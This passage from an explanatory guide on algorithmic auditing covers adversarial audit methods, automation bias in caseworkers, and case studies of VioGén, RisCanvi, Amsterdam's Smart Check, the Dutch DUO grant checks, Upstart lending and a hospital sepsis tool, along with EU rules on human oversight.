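| **Code, training data and staff** | Which inputs, labels and choices could cause the difference, and what alternatives exist | What happened to real applicants, unless the auditor also has the records |

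Deeper access to a system does not always replace simpler kinds. The researchers who had the application records could tell how pymetrics' models treated later applicants, but the auditors who examined its code could not. An auditor who can negotiate only one kind of access should therefore choose the kind that fits the question. The institute needs the city's records more than the vendor's code to find out whether the benefits tool flags group B more often. To test whether removing "record consistency" would help, it needs a working copy of the model, or at least a way to rescore applications without that feature.

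### Adversarial audits

An adversarial audit, in which the auditor collects evidence without relying on the auditee, can also be done on its own when regulators or affected communities have no access to a system. Galdon Clavell strongly recommends one for high-risk systems. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits journalists, academics and other third parties with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, which have led to lawsuits, recalls and redesigns.

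Two of the four main ways to collect the evidence are scraping and interviews. Scraping means using software to copy information from websites. An auditor could scrape thousands of pages to record the order in which a recruitment site lists candidates, but couldn't scrape the benefits tool's scores because they are not public. Interviews can uncover kinds of harm that aren't in any record, but they can't establish how common those harms are.

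People can also donate their own data, such as decision letters. These come from real cases, and a few may be enough to prove that a problem exists. However, people with a grievance have more reason to take part, so the tool will probably have flagged a larger share of donors than of all the people it assessed.

Invented profiles, like the paired testers in housing, can differ in a single characteristic, which makes them the best of the four for establishing cause. But they only show how a system treats invented people, who may differ from those who actually apply. They also work poorly when a system looks people up in other sources. For example, the benefits tool compares names with public records, which an invented applicant would not have.

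All these methods carry legal risks, which vary by country. Many websites' terms forbid scraping and false accounts, so a company may close the auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. Laws against unauthorised access to computers can apply if the auditor gets around a login or another technical barrier. In 2020 a US federal trial court ruled that researchers who planned to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles would not commit a crime under the main federal computer law just by breaking the sites' terms, but other courts do not have to follow that ruling. Data protection law can apply to scraped and donated data, even when the scraped pages are public. Sending invented claims to a benefits office could itself be an offence, and would take up caseworkers' time. The institute should take legal advice first, collect no more personal data than it needs and, where possible, ask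 the city for a test copy of the tool.

### When the auditee chooses the evidence

Even an auditor with extensive access may depend on the audited organization to supply the data and the version of the system to test. Raji, Xu and colleagues observe that the US Food and Drug Administration, despite its legal powers, has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks for medical AI, which are based on limited historical data. The results may be accurate for those data but still be a poor guide to how the system will perform on the patients a hospital treats.

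Even an honest auditee can provide unrepresentative evidence. A city might leave out paper applications because they are harder to export, or supply the vendor's latest version of a system when caseworkers still use the previous one. Research on deliberate manipulation has found that an auditor who sees only the data an auditee selected may be unable to distinguish it from a fair sample. Better statistics can't solve this, because the auditor doesn't know how the auditee chose the data.

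The main safeguard is for the auditor to choose the sample. The institute can ask for a list of every application number, check the total against a separate source such as the city's payment records, and draw the files at random. If 1% of the applications in the payment records are missing from the city's list, a random check of 300 payment records has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing application. Donated decision letters offer another check, since each should match an entry on the list. If the city can't find some of the files the institute selects, the institute should calculate its results twice, once counting the missing files as errors and once counting them as correct.

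Logs help establish which version made each decision if the system writes them automatically and nobody can alter them unnoticed. Liu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logging capabilities. With the logs, the institute can repeat its rescoring check from the documentation stage before relying on its other tests.

The auditor should test the system again after deployment, using recent applications and at times the auditee does not choose. If the false positive rate for group B was 20% in the test before launch and is 35% among recent applicants, the institute should report 35% as the current rate and look for the cause of the increase. If the city refuses to let the institute draw its own sample, the report should state that the results apply only to the files the city supplied.

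## How does an audit assess the people who use the system?

Selection and error rates describe a tool's output, but what happens to an applicant depends on what a caseworker does with it. Suppose two of the city's offices each receive an identical set of applications from groups C and D, for which the tool has false positive rates of 20% and 5%. Caseworkers review the flags and clear some of them:

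| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest applicants** | 500 | 800 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| **Harbour office clears** | 80 | 8 |
| **Still investigated there** | 20 (4%) | 32 (4%) |
| **Station office clears** | 20 | 32 |
| **Still investigated there** | 80 (16%) | 8 (1%) |

Under the tool alone, honest applicants in group C are four times as likely as those in group D to face an investigation. This gap disappears in the harbour office but widens to 16 times in the station office.

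The harbour office's equal rates could still come from careless work. If its caseworkers cleared 80% of group C's flags and 20% of group D's without looking at the evidence, they would also clear 320 of the 400 overstated claims that the tool had flagged in group C, and 32 of the 160 in group D. The office would then miss 84% of overstated claims in group C and 36% in group D, up from 20% in both. An auditor therefore has to check what reviewers do with correct flags as well as wrong ones.

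### Override records

The research institute already knows that caseworkers released 112 of group A's flagged applications and 8 of group B's. Suppose the separate team's check shows that all 120 claims were correct. Then every override was right, but the caseworkers caught only 9% of the wrong flags in group A and 1% of those in group B. The false positive rates fell only slightly, from 16.5% to 14.9% in group A and from 34.9% to 34.4% in group B.

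Caseworkers also override the tool in the other direction, by investigating people it did not flag. If they opened 200 such investigations and 120 concerned group B, which accounts for 16% of unflagged applications, the caseworkers' decisions would also be contributing to the disparity. A single override rate would not show this, so the institute should report each direction separately for each group.

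Override rates may differ between groups for reasons other than bias. For example, group A's applicants may more often attach a payslip that settles the matter. The institute can check whether the difference remains among files with similar scores and the same documents. It should also split the figures by caseworker, since a 5% override rate could mean that one person reviews flags carefully and the rest approve every flag.

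### Working conditions

Override records don't explain why caseworkers agree with the tool so often. For that, the institute needs to know how they work:

| Evidence | What the institute might find | Why it needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Time per case** | A median of 40 seconds on files that take ten minutes to read | Some caseworkers may read the papers before opening the file on screen |
| **Training** | A one-hour course that never mentions wrong flags | Experienced staff may have learned about them from colleagues |
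| **Screen and wording** | A red "high risk" label, with no mention that only one flag in four is right | Staff may have stopped noticing the label |
| **Workload** | Twice as many flags per caseworker since the cut-off fell to 70 | An average can hide a few very busy weeks |
| **Incentives** | A release needs a written reason, while an investigation takes one click | Managers may say that they welcome overrides |
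| **Observation and interviews** | Caseworkers look at the score before the application | People may be more careful when someone is watching |

An audit needs evidence from more than one row of the table. For example, if the log shows that caseworkers spend 40 seconds on each file, but they take ten minutes while the institute watches, the observed days are probably not typical.

### Tests with planted errors

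Automation bias is hard to establish from ordinary records. Zerilli et al., in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, describe it as well established that operators defer to a system more as it improves and leaves them less to do. Operators can therefore end up reviewing a better tool's output less carefully. A related problem is selective adherence, in which operators follow advice that fits a stereotype and question advice that doesn't.

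The institute can test for both by planting errors. It writes 80 invented applications in which the claim is plainly correct. Half carry a score of 85 and half carry no score, and within each half, 20 have a name typical of group A and 20 a name typical of group B. Different caseworkers get the score on different files, so that harder files don't distort the comparison. The results might be:

| Claims cleared | Name typical of group A | Name typical of group B |
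|---|---|---|
| **No score shown** | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| **Score of 85 shown** | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Overall, caseworkers clear 30 of 40 claims without a score and 12 of 40 with one. The evidence in the files is the same, so the score is changing their decisions. It also has more effect on claims with group B names, which points to selective adherence. If clearance rates had also differed by name without a score, ordinary prejudice would have been the likelier explanation. A second batch, with overstated claims and low scores, would show whether caseworkers also trust the tool when it fails to flag a problem.

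Testing staff with invented files avoids delaying anyone's rent payments. It seems fair to tell staff that tests will take place, but not when, and to reach an agreement with the city that managers will not use the results to discipline anyone.

### Experiments on human oversight

In a 2019 test of this kind, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's score made more accurate estimates than those who did not, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants. The participants were not judges, so the experiment is better evidence that this effect can occur than of its size in court.

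Officials may respond to advice differently from other people. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert.

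In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals who make hiring and lending decisions in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

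The researchers gave 460 participants no AI advice. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Without advice, participants favoured women and Germans. Advice from the fair model removed the preference for women but not for Germans. With advice from the generic model, participants discriminated against women, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

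Participants were equally likely to follow either model, and they did not defer blindly to either. When a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed which gender they favoured, so an auditor who saw this much disagreement in a log might wrongly conclude that oversight was working.

In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one, so the advice neither strengthened nor restrained those preferences. The data don't fully support the paper's broader conclusion that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the model and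 feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The institute can check whether the city's caseworkers get such guidance or feedback.

People deferred to AI much more in a 2025 experiment on résumé screening. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they also favoured it, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate, which may explain part of the difference from the Commission's experiment. Real shortlists often contain several similar candidates, and biased advice may have the most influence in those cases.

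### When people correct the tool

The best-known evidence that reviewers can reduce a disparity comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm, but it was 9% in their actual decisions. In interviews, staff described looking at the whole situation and adjusting for factors the algorithm could not take into account.

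For a time, a technical fault in the same county caused the software to show some staff miscalculated scores, which accidentally created a test of how they responded to errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the family and could apparently tell that the score did not fit it.

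The smaller racial gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because nobody learns for certain what happened to children whose cases the county did not investigate. But the county's trained staff were doing their ordinary job and had evidence the algorithm lacked, while participants in the laboratory experiments mostly had only a short profile and a recommendation. This suggests the institute should ask what caseworkers know about an applicant that the tool doesn't, and whether they have time to use it.

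### VioGén

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Eticas, the auditing firm that Galdon Clavell runs, offered the Interior Ministry a free confidential audit, but the ministry did not accept. Eticas then audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence.

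According to Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, and they left it unchanged in 95% of cases, a figure from a 2014 study. Officials were still giving roughly the same figure ten years later in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their risk level. Many had answered while still in shock, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Eticas overstates the evidence when it treats the 80% as the share of cases with poor or biased input, because a woman's difficulty with the questions does not prove that the officer recorded a wrong answer. The women also all came from one charity's network, and Eticas acknowledges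 that it cannot generalise from so few people.

The interviews reveal a human influence that override records would not show. An officer turns a frightened person's account into yes-or-no answers before the software calculates anything. If officers took some women less seriously, their answers would be biased, but the resulting score would seem right to them and give them little reason to override it. An auditor could test for this by having several officers fill in the form from the same recorded interview.

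The 95% figure does not show how often officers should have raised the level. The New York Times found the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed by partners or former partners, and VioGén had rated 55 of them at one of the two lowest levels. One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after the police accepted a low score. She had been tired during questioning, and neighbours said the police had not interviewed them. About 83% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, compared with 56% of these women, so the software seems to have some ability to recognise danger, although it missed more than half of these cases.

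The Interior Ministry replied to the newspaper, not to Eticas's audit. It said that homicides are too rare to predict accurately, and that some happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It also called VioGén's contribution to reducing violence an "incontestable fact". According to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15%, but policing and the law also changed over those years, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the software.

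A second reviewer offers little protection if both reviewers rely on the same score. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. When a process includes two human reviewers, an auditor should check whether the second looks at any new evidence.

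The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The police had been using a new version since October 2024, and Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) announced a new protocol for 1 July 2025. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, the new model drops the lowest risk level. Officers therefore no longer see a label they could take to mean there is no risk. Their role may have changed less. Sanz Gallardo (2026) writes that officers can formally adapt the assessment, but that in practice the recommendation determines which measures they consider first.

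### RisCanvi

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of a sentence. The full version uses 43 risk factors, and staff update the results every six months. Judges see the results in reports on prisoners who apply for parole.

Staff can change a RisCanvi result but hardly ever do. A justice department official said they do so in 1% of cases (Pascual, 2021, in *RisCanvi*). Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* puts the share at under 5% and concludes that the system is largely automated. The department described the system differently in a 2021 statement recorded in the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Resolución de procedimiento sancionador núm. PS 9/2023* (2023), saying that RisCanvi helps guide the board of professionals who assess each prisoner but never determines their decision.

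Both accounts could be true, because a board can leave a score unchanged and still make a decision that goes against it. An auditor could check whether scores influence the board by comparing its decisions on prisoners with similar files but different scores. Galdon Clavell says in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) that nobody measures how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

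Two audits of RisCanvi reached different conclusions, partly because they examined different things. Eticas interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and compared the tool's risk factors with public data on 3,600 people released in 2015. It found that prisoners did not know about the system and many professionals did not understand it. Eticas judged the tool unreliable and unfair. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's development, replied that it had changed substantially since 2015 and reduces mistakes about whom to release. The justice department had not replied to Desmarais by publication.

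The other auditor, the data firm Dribia Data Research, had the department's own records. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) reports no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, though that version gave a high rating to only 19% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend. A shorter screening version more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. According to a footnote, these are the algorithm's errors, calculated without considering what staff do after seeing a result. They therefore don't show whether staff treat prisoners from different groups differently.

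Staff would not necessarily make better predictions by overriding the score more often. Carlos Castillo, a researcher who had access to the algorithm, told Pascual that people who judge prisoners from the same 43 items predict about as well as RisCanvi does. Staff are more likely to improve on the score if they know something that isn't on the form.

### Appeal and redress

Appeals give the people affected a chance to correct errors that reviewers missed. In the benefits example, 1,680 honest applicants still face an investigation after the caseworkers' 120 releases. Suppose 84 of them complain and 56 of those get their money early. The city could report that two in three complaints succeed, although 97% of the honest applicants under investigation wait the full six weeks. If 70 of the complaints come from group A and 14 from group B, then 6% of those in group A complain, compared with only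 2% in group B. The institute should ask whether the city explains the procedure in the languages applicants read, and whether it answers complaints before their rent is due.

People can't challenge a score they don't know about. The Catalan Data Protection Authority found that the justice department had not given new prisoners all the information the law required about their data, including their right to complain to the authority. Help from a specialist can also matter. A Spanish woman named Luz told The New York Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

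In the EU, a person who suspects discrimination can also turn to an equality body, an independent public institution that assists victims and investigates discrimination. WIDE+ (2025) reports that these bodies are also starting to monitor the use of AI in hiring. Under Galdon Clavell's checklist, auditors look for a documented procedure for bringing in a human when an affected person asks for one. The institute would also want this human to be someone other than the caseworker who made the decision.

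Organisations do not always fix the cause of an error after someone wins an appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their incomes, continued despite a series of tribunal decisions against it and critical official reports. The government changed course only under the threat of legal liability. An auditor should therefore check whether the organisation looks for other people with the same problem after a successful appeal.

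### What the law requires of human oversight

The EU's data protection regulation, the AI Act and the directive on platform work all require human oversight, as Baldini notes in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under the data protection regulation, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The test in British law is also whether the human involvement was meaningful.

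In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An override rate of 1% or 5% would be relevant evidence of whether the lender does so, though a court would also want to know why people agreed with the score.

Eticas points out that a provision of Spanish administrative law requires public bodies to arrange supervision and, where appropriate, audits, but only for fully automated actions. The provision does not cover VioGén because an officer takes part, even if the officer almost never changes the result. Eticas argues that the law should also require independent audits of systems like VioGén.

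Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum override rate, which is sensible, since staff could meet a quota by overriding the wrong cases.

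The biased model influenced participants in the Commission's experiment despite an explicit warning, so awareness may not be enough. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring the decisions people make with AI and setting clear guidelines on when to override it. For the benefits tool, the institute could ask the city to review a random sample of flagged files every month without showing the reviewer the score. The city would then see how often its caseworkers miss a wrong flag in each group, and could restore the old cut-off of 80 if the caseworkers don't have time to review flags properly.

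## What have audits of whole systems found?

The benefits tool is a made-up example, but auditors have examined several real systems, from their documents to the decisions people made with them. Two Dutch systems chose which people to check in welfare and student-grant programmes. A third system helps American lenders decide who gets a loan, and two more help hospital staff recognise illness and injury.

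### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had made that choice by reading each file. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The model scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the files it investigated.

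The city tested the model for bias, and journalists then repeated and extended its tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains their methods. In response to a public records request in 2023, the city gave the journalists the code, the documents and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* states that, as far as the journalists know, nobody had done this before.

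The documentation already gave reasons to doubt the training data. Amsterdam had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement.

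To identify risks, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and advocates. The council's feedback led the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It called for an end to the experiment, but the city went ahead.

For the first model, Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures:

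| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, among all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrong flags, among all flags** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on that measure, and 1.7 times as likely on the third, the ordinary false positive rate. The figures differ because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were not worth investigating, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. The city's measure is more practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing whether the applicants the model didn't flag were worth investigating.

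The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city compared these results with its caseworkers' record, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias against migrants. Suppose staff had labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of those 40 Western applicants counts as 1.25 people and each of the other 60 as 0.83, half of the weighted Western group is labelled worth investigating. Counting each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the other 40 as 1.25 gives the same share, so the model no longer learns that one group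 is more often worth investigating. After the reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal.

However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but this overstates the case because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

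Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low because the training data contained so many suspicious files, but that would explain the number of wrong flags better than who received them. Some of the gap could be due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, z would be about 1.8, just short of significance. The staff who checked the flags may also have cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, which would make more of those groups' flags count as wrong. That explanation would fit the caseworkers' earlier record but not the first model's results.

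The journalists also found that full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

In November 2023 the Amsterdam official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still gives the result from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

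The journalists had to trust the city's totals, though they largely matched its internal reports. City staff could not reproduce their own split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not use them to check how the model treated groups such as migrant women. The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications independently during the pilot. If they didn't, the city had no direct comparison between the model and its staff.

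### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO's algorithm scored every student who received the grant for living away from home. Employees then went down the list in order of score and chose by hand which students to visit for a check. An audit of the score alone would have missed most of the disparity.

The risk came to light in 2023, when lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background. These clients may not have been typical of everyone DUO checked, but the figure was high enough to warrant investigation. DUO commissioned the non-profit Algorithm Audit to examine the whole process, and the education ministry commissioned the accounting firm PwC.

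Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of its two reports, covers DUO's documents on the score. DUO said it had developed the score 13 years earlier and no longer had every relevant record, and the auditors could not tell whether they had received all the surviving ones. They found no sign that DUO had ever checked whether some demographic groups received higher scores. In 2019, after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, DUO had examined the score for direct discrimination and concluded there was none, but it apparently never considered indirect discrimination. The score's three criteria (type of education, age and distance from parents) had been public since 2012. The auditors found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about them.

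The auditors next tested whether the criteria predicted misuse of the grant. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse by 3.6% (about 14 students) and 3.8% (about 11). Some distances from the parents' home were consistently linked with misuse, but age and type of education were not. Because there were so few cases of misuse, a larger sample might have shown links with age and type of education too.

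The selection process as a whole found misuse far more often, in 38.9% of checks in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. Algorithm Audit therefore describes the risk profiling as effective. But these results reflect both the score and the employees' choices, so they do not show how much the score contributed.

The first report could not measure differences by migration background, because Statistics Netherlands had not yet supplied the data. PwC had worked from migration statistics for whole postcodes and could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated like cases alike. The official totals arrived in May 2024, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to follow students through each step:

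| Share of students with a non-European migration background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **All grant recipients** | 22% | 39% |
| **Students rated high risk** | 36% | 38% |
| **Students whom employees selected for a check** | 63% | 69% |

In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, 6.2 times as likely to be selected, and 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse. In 2019, they were slightly less likely to be rated high risk (0.9 times), but still 3.6 times as likely to be selected.

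The 0.9 offers only limited reassurance. The algorithm put students in an "unknown" category if it had no address for either parent, which was common among students born outside Europe. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high-risk categories. The two years also covered different students, because from 2015 the only new students who could claim the grant were those starting vocational courses. Algorithm Audit bases its main conclusions on 2014, when university students were still included.

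Even the 2014 gap would have passed the four-fifths rule. DUO selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background for a check and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. If not being checked counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 0.97, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

To examine human use, the auditors compared students with similar ratings. Employees were 5.5 times as likely to select a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin among those rated high risk in 2014, and 1.8 times as likely among those rated low risk. Part of the disparity in the high-risk group may reflect differences in score within it, since the group combined two risk categories and students with a non-European background were most concentrated in the top one.

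The auditors found no evidence of prejudice among individual employees, and their first report points to the work instructions. These told employees to look for students who lived close to their parents or with relatives, although the risk score already accounted for distance. In 2014, students recorded as living 0 km from their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit. The instructions also excluded student houses from visits. Algorithm Audit recommended that DUO stop using the same criterion at more than one step, but did not investigate how much each instruction contributed to the gap.

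Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the education minister had already withdrawn the risk profiles and ordered random checks. Random checks spread the burden equally across groups, but at the rates above, DUO would need about 2,700 of them to find 100 cases of misuse, compared with about 260 checks under the old process.

Algorithm Audit left it to lawyers to decide whether the process was discriminatory. The government apologised in March 2024, and Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) also calls the system discriminatory. DataGuidance reports that about 21,500 students were checked between 2013 and 2022, and that the data protection authority found DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. DUO had also failed to evaluate how well the algorithm worked,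 according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). In 2026 a state commission recommended that public services stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

The audit could not determine whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO found more misuse among them, but it also scrutinized them more, and the random samples were too small to answer the question. The auditors also could not check whether inspectors judged students differently during home visits depending on their background. Students with a non-European background made up 79% to 85% of those who objected to a decision, but the auditors found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

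### Upstart and the search for a less discriminatory model

Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to help lenders decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, argued that the company's use of education data could make loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart, the consumer group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model's effects. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

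Relman Colfax had the company's cooperation, but had to infer applicants' race from their names and addresses. It found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, and that the gap was large enough to justify looking for a less discriminatory model.

An auditor can search for a less discriminatory alternative by training many versions of the model. Some versions leave out a variable or change its weight, while others add a penalty for unequal approval rates to the quantity that the training process minimises. The auditor then compares each version's accuracy with its effect on each group. In an invented example, a lender tests three models on 10,000 people whose repayment records it knows, and each model approves 5,000 of them:

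| | Current model | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact ratio for Black applicants** | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| **Approved borrowers who default** | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% |

Alternative 2 would clearly cost the lender money, because it leads to 75 more defaults. Alternative 1 leads to only 10 more, and its default rate is well within the current model's 95% confidence interval of about 7.2% to 8.8%. A civil rights group could therefore argue that there is no detectable difference in performance between Alternative 1 and the current model. The lender could reply that its best estimate is still a loss, and that an increase of 0.2 percentage points would mean 2,000 more defaults over a million loans.

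Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on when a model that narrows the gap between groups, but appears slightly less accurate, counts as a real alternative. The monitorship ended in 2024 without resolving the disagreement.

More data would help, but perhaps not enough. If the two models were tested on separate sets of borrowers, the lender would need about 290,000 approved loans per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8.0% and 8.2%. Testing both on the same people would reduce that number. The lender should also use fresh data, because the current model and an alternative picked from hundreds for its fairness may both have been chosen partly because of lucky test results. It seems best for both sides to agree on an acceptable loss of accuracy before they see any results.

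An audit of this kind also has a selective labels problem, which the invented example leaves out. A less discriminatory model would approve some people whom the current one rejects. The lender can only estimate whether those people would repay, so the two sides can also disagree about that estimate.

### Medical algorithms

The fourth case is software that predicts which children are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, describe how staff at Duke University's health innovation institute tried out a new audit framework on this software. The framework is for internal use by health-care organisations, so this was not a third-party audit.

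HEAAL follows a tool through eight decision points, from choosing the problem to monitoring the tool in use. It sets out 37 procedures for an existing tool and 34 for a new one, and lists the people and data that each requires. Its designers drew on a workshop of 77 people from ten health-care organisations and four partners. Their earlier interviews with 89 people, including 13 specialists in AI ethics and bias, had found no consensus on how to assess an AI product's effect on health inequities.

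The first version grouped its procedures by topic, such as fairness or transparency. The data scientists who applied it to the sepsis software had to go back and forth, repeating similar analyses, so they asked for the procedures to follow the stages of the tool's life. They also wanted the instructions to specify whose approval they needed, because "engage" a stakeholder was too vague. A project manager and two data scientists then tried the second version. They liked the new order, and the manager found that the work took substantial effort but helped reveal potential gaps in algorithms.

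These trials are modest evidence that following a fixed order saves work. They tested whether staff could use the framework but not whether it catches biased predictions, so they provide little information about how safe the software was for different groups of children.

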